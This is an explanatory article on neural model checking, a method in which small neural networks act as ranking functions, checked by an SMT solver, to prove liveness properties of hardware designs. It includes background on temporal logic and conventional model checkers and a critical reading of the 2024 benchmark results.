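# Neural model checking of hardware by Mirco Giacobbe and co-authors

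## How hardware was proved correct before 2024

Neural model checking is a method for proving that a hardware design meets its specification. A small neural network serves as the proof, and a conventional solver checks it. Mirco Giacobbe and Abhinandan Pal (University of Birmingham), Daniel Kroening (Amazon Web Services), and Michael Tautschnig (Amazon Web Services and Queen Mary University of London) introduced the method in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The same four extended it a year later in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*. Apart from the network, most of the method's ingredients are decades old, and it is hard to understand without them.

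A bug in a manufactured chip is permanent, so design teams put a lot of work into finding bugs before manufacture. Giacobbe and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which verification took 40% of the time of the median project for reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) and 60% for custom chips (ASICs). One standard technique is to simulate the design on chosen or random inputs and watch for misbehaviour. This finds bugs but cannot show that none remain. A design with just two 32-bit registers has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of register values, and simulating each one once, at a billion per second, would take almost 600 years.

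Model checking decides automatically whether every possible execution of a system satisfies a formal specification. If one does not, the tool usually returns a counterexample, an execution that violates the specification. The guarantee is only as good as the specification, and Biere, Cimatti and colleagues point out in *Bounded Model Checking* (2003) that nobody can check whether the specification matches what the engineer meant. They also report that users ran model checkers mostly to find bugs, alongside simulation, and less often to prove that there were none.

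### Specifications in temporal logic

For a model checker, a design consists of registers, inputs and an update rule that fixes the registers' next values at each tick of the clock. A state is one assignment of values to all of these, and an execution is an infinite sequence of states that follows the update rule. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about such sequences. SystemVerilog Assertions, the notation that hardware engineers actually write, rests on it. LTL adds four main operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

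- G p, "always p". G ¬(grant_a ∧ grant_b) means that an arbiter never gives the bus to two devices at once.
- X p, "p at the next clock cycle". G (rst → X zero) means that whenever the reset line is on, the counter reads zero one cycle later.
- F p, "eventually p". F ready means that a display controller finishes its start-up sequence at some point.
- p U q, "p until q". busy U done means that a transmitter holds its busy signal until it raises done, and that it does raise done.

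The operators can be nested. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that p holds forever from some point on. A typical specification from the 2024 experiments is FG ¬rst → GF sig, which means that if the resets eventually stop, the timer keeps firing.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite execution is enough to violate it. For example, one cycle with both grants on violates the arbiter's specification, whatever happens afterwards. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and only an infinite execution can violate it. No finite run can violate F ready, because the controller might still become ready in the next cycle. If a finite-state design violates a liveness property, it always has a violating execution in the shape of a lasso, a path into a loop that the design can repeat forever without the good event.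 Many specifications combine safety and liveness, such as busy U done, which requires that busy does not drop before done (safety) and that done eventually arrives (liveness).

### From a specification to a ranking function

The standard way to prove that all executions satisfy an LTL specification Φ is to show that no execution satisfies its negation ¬Φ. The 2024 method uses this approach unchanged.

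The model checker translates the negation of Φ into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite sequences and accepts those on which it can visit states marked as fair infinitely often. Algorithms for translating any LTL formula into such an automaton have existed since the 1980s. The model checker then runs the design and the automaton together on one clock. Each state of this combined system, called the product, consists of a state s of the design and a state q of the automaton, and it is fair when q is fair. The design violates Φ exactly when some execution of the product visits fair states infinitely often, so proving the design correct means showing that no such execution exists.

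A ranking function does this. It assigns to every product state a value V(s, q), for instance a natural number, such that for every transition from (s, q) to (s′, q′):

1. V(s, q) ≥ V(s′, q′), so the value never rises;
2. if q is fair, V(s, q) > V(s′, q′), so the value falls strictly on leaving a fair state.

Suppose an execution starts at value n. The value decreases by at least one each time the execution leaves a fair state, and no step increases it, so the execution can leave fair states at most n times. It therefore visits them only finitely often, and the automaton does not accept it. The argument relies only on the fact that natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so it works for any order with that property (a "well-founded" order).

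A timer with three states shows the whole construction. Its only register, c, runs through 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on, and the signal tick is on whenever c is 0. The specification is GF tick: the timer ticks infinitely often. Its negation is FG ¬tick: from some point on, the timer never ticks again. A two-state automaton recognises this. It starts in q0, which is not fair, and at each cycle it may stay there or move to q1. State q1 is fair and has a single transition, back to itself, which is available only while tick is off. To accept, the automaton has to move to q1 at some moment and remain there forever. The product has six states, and these values form a valid ranking function:

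| Automaton state | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| q1 (fair) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Transitions within the top row keep the value at 2, and transitions from the top row to the bottom row cannot raise it. Along the bottom row, the value falls from 2 to 1 to 0. At c = 0 the tick is on, so q1 has no available transition and the run stops. Therefore no execution stays in q1 forever, and the timer meets its specification.

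If the timer had a pause input that could freeze c at 1, the product would gain a transition from (c = 1, q1) to itself. Condition 2 would then require the ranking function's value at that state to be smaller than itself, so no ranking function would exist. This is correct, because a timer paused forever stops ticking.

If the timer is widened to 32 bits, the table grows to more than eight billion entries, but the rule behind it hardly changes. The value is c in q1 and the largest possible c in q0. Very large state spaces can have very short ranking functions if these are written in terms of whole numbers (engineers say "at word level") rather than single bits, but a person or a program has to find the rule.

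### The conventional engines

Industrial model checkers mostly use logic over individual bits to compute with sets of states or to search for violations, rather than looking for such rules.

The first model checkers listed reachable states one by one, which limited them to a few million states. Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) made it possible to check systems with 10²⁰ states. A BDD is a compact graph for a Boolean function, which can describe a whole set of states. The model checker starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly adds every state reachable in one more step, stopping when it finds a bad state or there are no new states to add. According to Biere and colleagues, BDDs led Intel and IBM to use model checking in their in-house tools.

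The graphs can take up too much memory because their size can grow exponentially and depends heavily on the order of the variables. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) wrote that the practical limit was then hundreds of state variables. Arithmetic is particularly difficult. For a multiplier, the BDD of the middle output bit grows exponentially with the word width under every variable ordering.

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within k clock cycles, without computing the set of reachable states. It writes out those cycles of the design as one large propositional formula and runs a SAT solver, a program that decides whether such a formula can be true. If the solver finds no violation, k is increased. The method is very good at finding bugs. In 2003 it typically outperformed BDDs when k was below 60 to 80 cycles.

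Bounded model checking alone does not prove a design correct, because a clean result for 80 cycles does not rule out an error in cycle 81. There is always a depth, called the completeness threshold, beyond which searching further adds nothing. But *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) notes that finding the smallest such depth is in general as hard as solving the original problem, and that the usual estimates of it are too large to explore in practice. A 32-bit counter, for example, can run for about four billion cycles before it repeats a state.

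IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, proves safety properties without a time bound. It maintains a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂, …, where each Fᵢ holds in every state reachable within i steps and possibly in others. If a state that satisfies the last formula can reach a bad state in one step, IC3 either traces it back to the initial states, which yields a real counterexample, or adds a clause that excludes it. It also pushes these clauses forward along the sequence. When two neighbouring formulas coincide, they describe an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the initial states and that no transition leaves. This set also contains no bad state, so the safety property holds.

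IC3 can be much faster than BDD-based checking. In *Verification of railway interlocking*, Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues (2016) modelled the signalling logic of a Belgian station with 32 routes. A BDD engine had not finished after a day, while a version of IC3 checked ten invariants on the full model in 80 seconds. But IC3 works on individual bits, and *Leveraging Datapath Propagation in IC3 for Hardware Model Checking* (2023) reports that its efficiency "degenerates rapidly" as words get wider.

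IC3 alone can check only safety properties, so liveness needs a further step. One option is to add a second copy of every state variable, save a state in it, and check whether the design can return to that state after passing through a fair one. This turns a liveness question into a single safety question but doubles the number of state variables. In 2012, Claessen and Sörensson proposed a lighter alternative, called k-liveness, in *A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts*. It uses a safety checker such as IC3 to try to prove that no execution visits fair states more than k times, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the liveness property holds in a finite design, some k must work. Otherwise, some execution would visit fair states more often than there are states, so it would visit one of them twice and could repeat that loop forever, violating the property.

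For the three-state timer the bound is k = 3. For a 32-bit version it is 2³², and each increase of k attaches another small circuit to the design. Plain k-liveness therefore handles the 32-bit timer badly, but Claessen and Sörensson also describe a preprocessing step that can lower the required k a good deal. It looks for signals that must eventually settle, and they name counters as a case where such signals exist. Successful proofs tend to need small bounds. In *k-FAIR = k-LIVENESS + FAIR*, Ivrii, Nevo and Baumgartner found an average k of 6 to 10, depending on how often the tool repeated the preprocessing, over 100 true properties that all their variants could prove. They write that the safety queries stop scaling when k has to be large.

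So the 2025 paper is right that IC3 alone falls short on liveness, but its remark slightly understates what the tools built around IC3 can do. Liveness checking was still the weaker part of the field. In *Avoiding the Shoals*, Xia, Cimatti and colleagues tested a new algorithm, rlive, against the established ones on 223 liveness problems from the 2015 and 2017 hardware model checking competitions. With a limit of one hour per problem, the best configuration solved 159 and the best version of k-liveness solved 146. The competition had not held a liveness track since 2017.

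### Ranking functions learned from program runs

Researchers had used ranking functions since the 1960s to prove that software terminates. A ranking function is a quantity that falls at every iteration of a loop and cannot fall forever, so the loop must end. Classical tools derive this function from the program text by symbolic reasoning, which works well for linear functions and simple loop conditions but much less well for more complex ones.

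Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, which appeared at a software engineering conference in 2022, tried learning the ranking function instead. One of their examples is a loop that increases x while x < y or x < z. No linear combination of the three variables is a valid ranking function if they range over all integers, but max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0) is one, and a neural network with two hidden neurons can compute it exactly. Their tool runs a Java program on random inputs and records the variables at each pass through the loop. It then trains a network whose output cannot go below zero, with a penalty wherever the output fails to drop by a fixed amount between consecutive passes. Finally, an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula over data such as integers or bit-vectors can be satisfied, checks whether the drop occurs on every possible iteration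 and not just on the recorded ones. The network counts as a proof of termination only if it passes this check, so bad training can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

Networks with seven neurons proved termination for an average of 77% of 110 existing benchmark programs, compared with 89% for the established tool AProVE and 86% for Ultimate. On 14 further programs, the neural tool did better, with 93% against 21% for AProVE and about 7% for Ultimate. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote those 14 programs to feature loop conditions that were nonlinear or contained an "or", so the results show a weakness in the older tools but don't show how often it matters. The benchmarks left out function calls, programs with more than two nested loops and programs that do not terminate.

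Some failures came from the training data. Traces of a loop that counts to ten million are too long to collect, and the network goes untrained on branches that random inputs rarely reach. Other failures came from the checker, which sometimes needed an extra fact about the program, such as that two variables are always equal, and had only a simple heuristic for guessing such facts. When a check failed, the tool reported an inconclusive result and stopped.

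None of this applied directly to a chip. A processor or bus controller is supposed to run forever, so its proof can't rely on a quantity that falls at every step. For LTL, the quantity needs to fall only when the system leaves a fair state and may stay level on other steps, so the network must rank combined states of the hardware and the automaton. The check also had to work on the fixed-width bit-vectors that hardware uses, whereas a trained network computes with real numbers. Neural networks had already served as proofs for control systems, software and probabilistic programs, but Giacobbe and colleagues were the first to use them this way for hardware.

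## The 2024 method for training and checking a neural proof

The 2024 method takes a hardware design written in SystemVerilog, a standard hardware description language, and an LTL specification. It simulates the design together with the Büchi automaton for the negated specification and records the transitions. It then trains a small neural network to act as a ranking function on those transitions, rounds the trained weights to integers, and uses an SMT solver to search for any transition, recorded or not, on which the rounded network fails. If the solver finds one, the method adds it to the data and trains the network again. If the solver proves that none exists, the design meets its specification.

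### A buffer that fills and drains

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a buffer controller small enough to check by hand. A 3-bit register, cnt, holds the number of packets in the buffer, and a 1-bit register, m, records whether the buffer is filling or draining. The count rises by one each clock cycle until it reaches 7, when the signal ful comes on. It then falls by one each cycle until it reaches 0, when the signal emp comes on and the buffer starts to fill again. The specification, GF ful ∧ GF emp, requires the buffer to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often.

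An execution violates this if, from some point on, the buffer is never full again or never empty again. The automaton for such violations has three states. It starts in q0, which is not fair, and can stay there indefinitely. It can move to q1 while ful is off, or to q2 while emp is off. Both of these states are fair. The only transition from q1 is a loop back to itself, available only while ful is off, and q2 has a loop available only while emp is off. Staying in q1 forever means the buffer is never full again, and staying in q2 forever means it is never empty again.

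These are the ranks that the network assigns over one full round of filling and draining, which takes 14 clock cycles:

| cnt | m | rank in q0 | rank in q1 (fair) | rank in q2 (fair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
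| 5 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

In q1, the rank is one more than the number of clock cycles until the buffer is next full. In q2, it is one more than the number of cycles until the buffer is next empty. In q0, it is 14, the highest value in the table, so no move out of q0 can raise the rank.

Every step that the product can take from q1 or q2 lowers the rank by exactly 1. The table also shows the rank jumping from 1 to 14 in two places: in the q1 column as the count goes from 7 to 6, and in the q2 column as the count goes from 0 to 1. These jumps don't break the rule that a ranking function must never rise, because the product can only take a step if the automaton has a transition for it. When the count is 7, ful is on, and the loop on q1 needs ful to be off. The product state (cnt = 7, q1) therefore has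 no successor, and a run that reaches it ends there. The state (cnt = 0, q2) has no successor either, because emp is on. The jumps appear in the table because it lists a rank for every state of the design, whether or not the product can step from one to the next.

The rank in q2 is 1 + Clamp(14m − 2cnt; 15) + Clamp(cnt; 15), where Clamp(x; u) limits x to the range from 0 to u. While the buffer fills, m is 1 and the rank is 15 − cnt. While it drains, m is 0, so the first clamp gives 0 and the rank is 1 + cnt. No linear formula in cnt and m could do this, because the coefficient of cnt would have to be negative while the buffer fills and positive while it drains. The formula for q1 has one more clamped term, so a hidden layer of three neurons is enough for the whole controller.

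### Sampling and training

The tool collects data by simulating the product for a limited number of clock cycles, starting from random register values and a random automaton state. It chooses the inputs at random, and also the automaton's transition when more than one is available. It then splits each run into single transitions (r, q, r′, q′), which hold the register values and the automaton state before and after one clock cycle. The order of the transitions doesn't matter, because the ranking conditions concern one transition at a time.

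Random starting points help with timers and counters. A simulation that started a 32-bit counter at 0 would need about four billion cycles to reach the top of its range, whereas a random start can begin at any value. Signals that come on too often or too rarely still cause problems. If a random reset came on in half of all cycles, a timer would run undisturbed for ten cycles only about once in a thousand attempts. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore skewed the odds for some reset and enable signals and for some of the automaton's choices, though they seldom had to.

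Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network V breaks the ranking conditions. For one transition the loss is

ReLU(V(r′, q′) − V(r, q) + ε · 1_F(q))

Here ReLU(x) is max(x, 0), 1_F(q) is 1 if q is fair and 0 otherwise, and ε is a positive margin that the user sets. The loss for the whole dataset is the average over its transitions. In their termination work, Giacobbe and colleagues used nearly the same expression, but applied the margin to every transition.

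In the step from cnt = 3 to cnt = 4 in q1, while the buffer fills, the ranks in the table make V fall from 5 to 4. With ε = 1, the loss is ReLU(4 − 5 + 1) = 0. If a half-trained network gave 5 and 7 instead, the loss would be ReLU(7 − 5 + 1) = 3, and training would push the 5 up, the 7 down, or both. If the network gave 5 and 5, the loss would be 1, because q1 is fair and the rank must fall there. For the same ranks in q0, the loss would be 0. Without the margin ε, a network that gave every state the same rank would have zero loss even though it proved nothing.

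Training must bring the loss to exactly zero, whereas most machine learning tolerates a small remaining error. Every term in the average is zero or positive, so the average is zero only if every sampled transition meets its condition with the full margin. One transition that fails its condition is enough to invalidate the proof, because an execution might use it to climb back to a high rank, pass through fair states on the way down, and repeat this forever. To make zero easier to reach, the tool trains the weights for one automaton state at a time while holding the rest fixed, and cycles through the automaton states until the total loss is zero.

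Every automaton state has a network of the same shape, but with its own weights. The network takes one number per register of the design as input. A normalisation layer scales these numbers to the range 0 to 100, using fixed factors computed from the data, so that a 16-bit counter does not outweigh a 1-bit flag. The next layer multiplies each input by its own trainable factor. Two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons follow. Each neuron computes a weighted sum plus a constant and clamps the result between 0 and an upper bound. A single output gives the rank. For a design with five registers, there are about a hundred trainable numbers per automaton state, which is very few by the standards of machine learning.

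Giacobbe and colleagues tested two of these choices by reversing them. The standard network succeeded on 93% of their 194 tasks, each consisting of one design at one parameter setting with one specification. A single network that took the automaton state as an extra input succeeded on 39%, although it solved nine of the ten tasks for a VGA display controller, while the standard network solved none of them. Replacing the element-wise factors with a fully connected layer reduced the success rate to 24%.

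### Rounding the network to integers

SMT solvers can handle formulas that mix a network's real numbers with a design's bit-vectors, but they are often slow. The tool therefore quantises the network, turning all its arithmetic into integer arithmetic, so that a solver specialised in bit-vectors can handle the network and the design together.

Suppose the tool keeps four binary digits after the point and one of the weights is 0.7. It multiplies the weight by 2⁴ = 16, gets 11.2, and drops the fraction, which leaves 11. A neuron with the value 3 likewise becomes 48. Multiplying 11 by 48 gives 528, which is scaled by 16 twice, once from each factor. The tool therefore shifts it four bits to the right, which divides it by 16 and gives 33. On the original scale that is 33/16, or about 2.06, whereas the exact product is 2.1.

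Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that, for image classifiers, rounding a real-valued network can remove a property it had or introduce one it lacked. Using more digits does not steadily improve matters. For example, 5/16 becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 when rounded to the nearest value with one, two and three binary digits after the point. So a network with zero loss before rounding may well break the conditions afterwards. The margin ε gives some protection. With four binary digits, the smallest possible fall between two integer ranks corresponds to 1/16 on the original scale, so a network whose rank was trained to fall by 1 has slack. But the method does not depend on this protection, because the solver checks the rounded network, which serves as the proof.

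The solver receives the network as a formula over bit-vectors, which the tool makes wide enough that no sum can overflow. Two rewritings of this formula speed up the solver:

- **Splitting positive from negative weights.** Negative numbers slowed the solver down considerably. The tool therefore turns a sum such as 3a − 2b + 4c − 5d into (3a + 4c) − (2b + 5d), where every multiplication involves only non-negative numbers and one subtraction remains.
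- **Replacing multiplication with shifts and additions.** By this stage the weights are constants, and every positive whole number is a sum of powers of two. Since 11 = 8 + 2 + 1, the product 11 × 48 equals 8 × 48 + 2 × 48 + 48, and multiplying by 8 or 2 just moves the bits three places or one place to the left.

Even with these tricks, the networks must be small. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that checking quantised networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient algorithm for the general case is very unlikely. In the image-classifier study by Giacobbe and colleagues, a solver took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes to compute an attack on a digit classifier with 890 neurons. The standard network for hardware has 13 hidden neurons per automaton state.

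### What the solver checks

The solver's formula covers a single clock cycle. It combines the design's update rule, the automaton's transitions, and the integer network Ṽ applied to the state before the cycle and to the state after it. The solver searches for register values, inputs and automaton states such that the product can move from (s, q) to (s′, q′) and

Ṽ(s, q) − 1_F(q) < Ṽ(s′, q′)

If q is not fair, this inequality means the rank rises. If q is fair, it means the rank fails to fall by at least 1. A short search is enough, unlike in bounded model checking, because conditions that hold on every transition also hold along executions of any length.

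If the solver finds a solution, it has found a transition on which the proof fails, either because the sampling missed it or because of the rounding. The tool adds this transition to the data and trains again, which the termination tool did not do. Giacobbe and colleagues needed retraining on only four of the 194 tasks, and three of those then succeeded.

If the solver proves that no solution exists, the ranking conditions hold on every transition of the product. A design with finitely many states also has finitely many ranks, so the network is a valid ranking function and the design meets its specification. As with the termination tool, poor training can only waste time. The same is true of gaps in the random samples and rounding errors, because the solver checks the rounded network itself for all register values and inputs.

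The same reasoning shows which parts of the software a user has to trust. The prototype links five existing tools, and a bug in two of them could only waste time:

| Tool | Job | Worst effect of a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | translates the negated specification into a Büchi automaton | false proof |
| Verilator | simulates the product to generate training data | wasted time |
| PyTorch | trains the network | wasted time |
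| EBMC | translates the SystemVerilog design into a formula | false proof |
| Bitwuzla | decides whether the combined formula has a solution | false proof |

### What a failed run leaves open

A successful run proves that the design meets its specification, but a failed run leaves the question open. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, improves the weights in small steps, so it may have stopped in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse. The solver may have run out of time, or the network may be unable to express the ranking function that the design needs. In their termination experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues found a program whose ranking function depended on whether a number was even or odd, which none of their networks could express. In principle, a large enough network could represent any ranking function by storing a separate rank for every state,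 like a lookup table, but Giacobbe and colleagues call this impractical for all but toy cases. Unlike a complete conventional algorithm, such as one based on BDDs, the 2024 method is not guaranteed to reach an answer on a finite design, even with unlimited time and memory.

The method also returns no bug trace. Suppose that an off-by-one error makes the buffer controller turn round at 6 packets, so that the buffer never fills. The product can then repeat a loop of 12 transitions in q1 forever, and each transition starts from a fair state. The changes in rank around any loop add up to zero, so the 12 loss terms add up to at least 12ε, whatever the weights are. If the data include the whole loop, training can never bring the loss to zero, and the user cannot tell this from a local minimum. If the data miss part of the loop, training may succeed, and the solver then returns a transition on which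 the rank does not fall. That transition shows that the network is not a valid proof, but it does not by itself show that the design is wrong, and the next round of training may only move the failure to another transition on the loop. An engineer who wants an execution to replay has to run a conventional model checker.

The method also does not suit netlists, because the network takes each register as a number. A netlist describes a design as logic gates and single bits, so a 32-bit counter appears as 32 separate bits. Giacobbe and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, because modern verification tools mostly work from Verilog code, which keeps each register whole.

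Unreachable states cause more trouble because the solver's formula does not include the design's initial states, so the ranking conditions must hold for every combination of register values, including those that never occur. The buffer controller has two of these, cnt = 0 with m = 1 and cnt = 7 with m = 0. They happen to be harmless because both lead straight into the normal sequence, and any transition from them that starts in a fair state lowers the rank from 8 to 7.

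The three-state timer, which counts 2, 1, 0 and ticks at 0, needs a two-bit register, which can also hold the value 3. If the update rule leaves 3 at 3, the product has a fair state with a transition to itself, as it did with the pause input. The method then cannot prove that the timer ticks infinitely often, even though the timer never reaches 3.

An inductive invariant would solve this by excluding the value 3 from the proof, but the 2024 method does not construct invariants. For the same reason, it cannot prove safety properties. Once an execution has violated a safety property, the automaton stays in a fair state forever, whatever the design does next. A correct design never puts the automaton in that state, but without an invariant the network still has to rank it, which is impossible. In 2025 Giacobbe and colleagues removed this limitation by training a single network to supply both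 the invariant and the ranks.

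## The 2024 tests against conventional model checkers

Giacobbe and colleagues built a benchmark of 194 tasks to compare the method with existing tools. They took ten small designs of the kind found in electronics textbooks, such as counters, display controllers and a serial transmitter, and gave each an adjustable parameter, such as the number of bits in a counter. Raising the parameter makes the circuit larger and adds states but does not change the specification. All the specifications are liveness properties, because the 2024 method cannot prove safety.

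Two of the designs show what the tasks are like. In the Delay design, a counter raises a signal, sig, after a fixed number of clock cycles, and a reset line sets the counter back to zero. It has two specifications:

- FG ¬rst → GF sig: if the resets eventually stop, sig comes on infinitely often.
- FG ¬rst → GF (sig ∧ X ¬sig): if the resets eventually stop, sig is infinitely often on in one cycle and off in the next. A faulty design in which sig came on and stuck would pass the simpler specification but fail this one.

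The 7-Segment design alternates between two displays. Its simpler specification, FG ¬rst → GF disp = 1, requires display 1 to be active infinitely often once the resets stop. The more complex one, FG ¬rst → (GF disp = 0 ∧ GF disp = 1), requires this of both displays.

Each tool had five hours per task on a machine with eight processor threads and 32 GB of memory. The conventional academic tools were ABC and nuXmv, the top performers in the liveness category of the hardware model checking competition. The other two were widely used commercial tools, which Giacobbe and colleagues call X and Y.

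### Tasks solved and the headline percentages

Within five hours, the neural method solved 180 tasks, tool X 156, nuXmv 117 and ABC 57. Tool Y solved none, timing out even on the serial transmitter, which the other three conventional tools always finished in under four seconds. That looks more like a set-up problem or an unsupported feature than a lack of speed, but Giacobbe and colleagues don't explain it and leave tool Y out of the rest of their analysis.

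In their introduction, Giacobbe and colleagues report that, averaged over all time limits under five hours, their method's lead in completed tasks is 60% over ABC, 34% over nuXmv and 11% over tool X. These figures are differences in percentage points. For each time limit, they took the share of the 194 tasks that their method had solved and subtracted the rival's share, then averaged the differences. The figures are easy to misread as relative increases, but 60% more than ABC's 57 tasks would be 91, about half of what the neural method solved. At five hours, the gaps are 63, 32 and 12 points. In relative terms, the neural method had by then solved about three times as many tasks as ABC, 54% more than nuXmv and 15% more than tool X.

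The average also hides how much the comparison with tool X depends on the time limit. The run times in the appendix give these counts:

| Time limit per task | Neural | Tool X | nuXmv | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 129 | 35 | 68 | 32 |
| 15 minutes | 140 | 144 | 72 | 34 |
| 1 hour | 162 | 150 | 97 | 47 |
| 5 hours | 180 | 156 | 117 | 57 |

With a 15-minute limit, tool X is slightly ahead. Its count jumps because 98 of its 156 successes took between 770 and 880 seconds, across nine of the ten designs and a wide range of sizes. Giacobbe and colleagues don't comment on this. A possible explanation is that tool X tries several algorithms on a fixed schedule, and the one that works on these tasks starts after about 13 minutes. If so, an experienced user might be able to start with that algorithm and finish much sooner, and part of the neural method's speed advantage would come from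 tool X's default settings.

The neural method was faster than both academic tools on 67% of the tasks, at least ten times faster on 34% and at least a hundred times faster on 4%. Against tool X, the figures were 75%, 29% and 2%. That 2% is four tasks, and tool X timed out on all of them. The comparisons count a timeout as five hours, so the true speedups could be larger.

### The formulas that tool X could not handle

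Tool X failed on 38 tasks. Two belong to a controller for the I²C bus, and the other 36 all involve the more complex formulas for three designs: Delay, 7-Segment and a counter that counts in Gray code, where only one bit changes at each step. Every formula in this table also assumes that the resets eventually stop:

| Design and formula | Tasks | Neural | Tool X | nuXmv | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
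| Delay: GF sig | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Delay: GF (sig ∧ X ¬sig) | 16 | 16 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 7-Segment: GF disp = 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 7-Segment: GF disp = 0 ∧ GF disp = 1 | 15 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Gray: GF sig | 11 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Gray: GF (sig ∧ X ¬sig) | 11 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Gray: GF sig ∧ GF ¬sig | 11 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The neural method solves all 53 tasks with the more complex formulas, while tool X solves 17 of them. Of the benchmark's other 141 tasks, tool X solves 139 and the neural method 127. The neural method's overall lead over tool X therefore depends on how many complex formulas the benchmark contains.

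On each of the three designs, nuXmv solved as many tasks with the complex formulas as with the simple one, so the complex formulas are not harder for every conventional tool. The two complex Gray formulas are logically equivalent, because a signal that is on infinitely often and off infinitely often must also switch from on to off infinitely often. Yet tool X proved the sixth-smallest Gray counter correct only with GF sig ∧ GF ¬sig, and the seventh only with GF (sig ∧ X ¬sig). This suggests that tool X's difficulty comes from how it processes the formula, and that rewording the specification might sometimes help. Because of this equivalence, the benchmark also contains 11 problems twice, though counting them once would still leave the neural method 18 or 19 tasks ahead.

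Tool X also scales better on the simple formulas. On the Delay design, its time stayed at about 800 seconds from the second-smallest task to the largest, while the neural method's time grew from 51 seconds to 8,684. On the largest version of a thermocouple controller, tool X took 786 seconds and the neural method took 13,042. The neural method was faster on 92 of the 141 tasks outside the complex group, but most of these were small or medium-sized.

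Compared with nuXmv, by contrast, the neural method did better on larger tasks. On the smallest Delay task, nuXmv took 2.5 seconds and the neural method 44. On the twelfth, nuXmv took 4,461 seconds and the neural method 412, and nuXmv timed out on the remaining four. There is therefore good evidence that the neural method scales better than the academic tools, but the evidence that it scales better than tool X is limited to the complex formulas.

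### Where the neural method lost, and where its time went

The neural method did worst on the VGA controller, which tracks the position of a pixel on a screen with one horizontal and one vertical counter. Tool X solved all ten tasks, nuXmv and ABC three each, and the neural method none. Training got stuck in local minima after a few minutes, and the rest of the five hours went unused. The method's other four failures were on the largest tasks of three other designs.

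The neural method solved all ten tasks for the serial transmitter, but slowly. The transmitter holds data in a register of adjustable width and sends it out bit by bit. It does no arithmetic on the register, so a wider register barely affects a conventional tool. The neural method still had to sample, train and check, which took between 29 seconds and half an hour.

Training took less time than the solver's check on 97% of the tasks, and on 46% it was at least ten times faster. It usually took less than five minutes, and on 70% of the tasks less than one. For the largest Gray counter with the formula GF (sig ∧ X ¬sig), training took 36 of the total 8,834 seconds. The solver therefore accounts for most of the growth in run time, even though it checks only a single clock cycle. A faster solver for quantised networks would help more than faster training, and Giacobbe and colleagues name specialised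 solvers as a topic for future work.

### Network size and variants

Giacobbe and colleagues also ran an ablation study, in which they changed one feature of the network at a time. Changing the sizes of the two hidden layers had a large effect on how many of the 194 tasks the network solved:

| Neurons in the two hidden layers | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 25% |
| 5 and 3 | 63% |
| 8 and 5 (standard) | 93% |
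| 15 and 8 | 74% |

Small networks often cannot express the ranking function, but they are quick to check. The network with 5 and 3 neurons was faster than the standard one on 94% of the tasks it solved, while the largest network was slower on 97% of those it solved.

The VGA failures depended on the network. The largest network solved four of the ten tasks. The variant with a single network for all automaton states solved nine, including five that neither nuXmv nor ABC had solved. Its times ranged from 82 seconds to almost four hours. It would be a poor default because it failed on most tasks for the other designs, but together the variants in the study solved all but five of the 194 tasks. A user with enough machines could run all the variants in parallel and take the first proof that passes the solver's check.

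### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that Giacobbe and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves. They accept that the results may not carry over to other workloads, but say they chose very common design patterns from the standard literature. In their 2025 paper, they add that the 2024 hardware model checking competition focused on safety properties, so it offered no ready-made liveness test. The 2015 and 2017 competitions included liveness problems, but these are circuits of gates and single bits, which the neural method cannot use.

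The reply explains why they needed a new benchmark, but it doesn't show that this one is representative. Most of the designs are built around one or two counters, which favours a method that looks for a short arithmetic rule over one that works on individual bits. The neural method is furthest behind on speed on the serial transmitter, where the arithmetic matters least. The benchmark also doesn't test designs that combine many interacting modules, as industrial chips do.

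Giacobbe and colleagues released their code and benchmark, so anyone can repeat the comparison with ABC and nuXmv. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison with commercial tools X and Y, because the paper doesn't name them or give their version numbers or settings. They also can't find out why tool X so often needs 800 seconds or why tool Y solves nothing. The 2025 paper compares the newer method only with academic tools, so it doesn't explain these results either.

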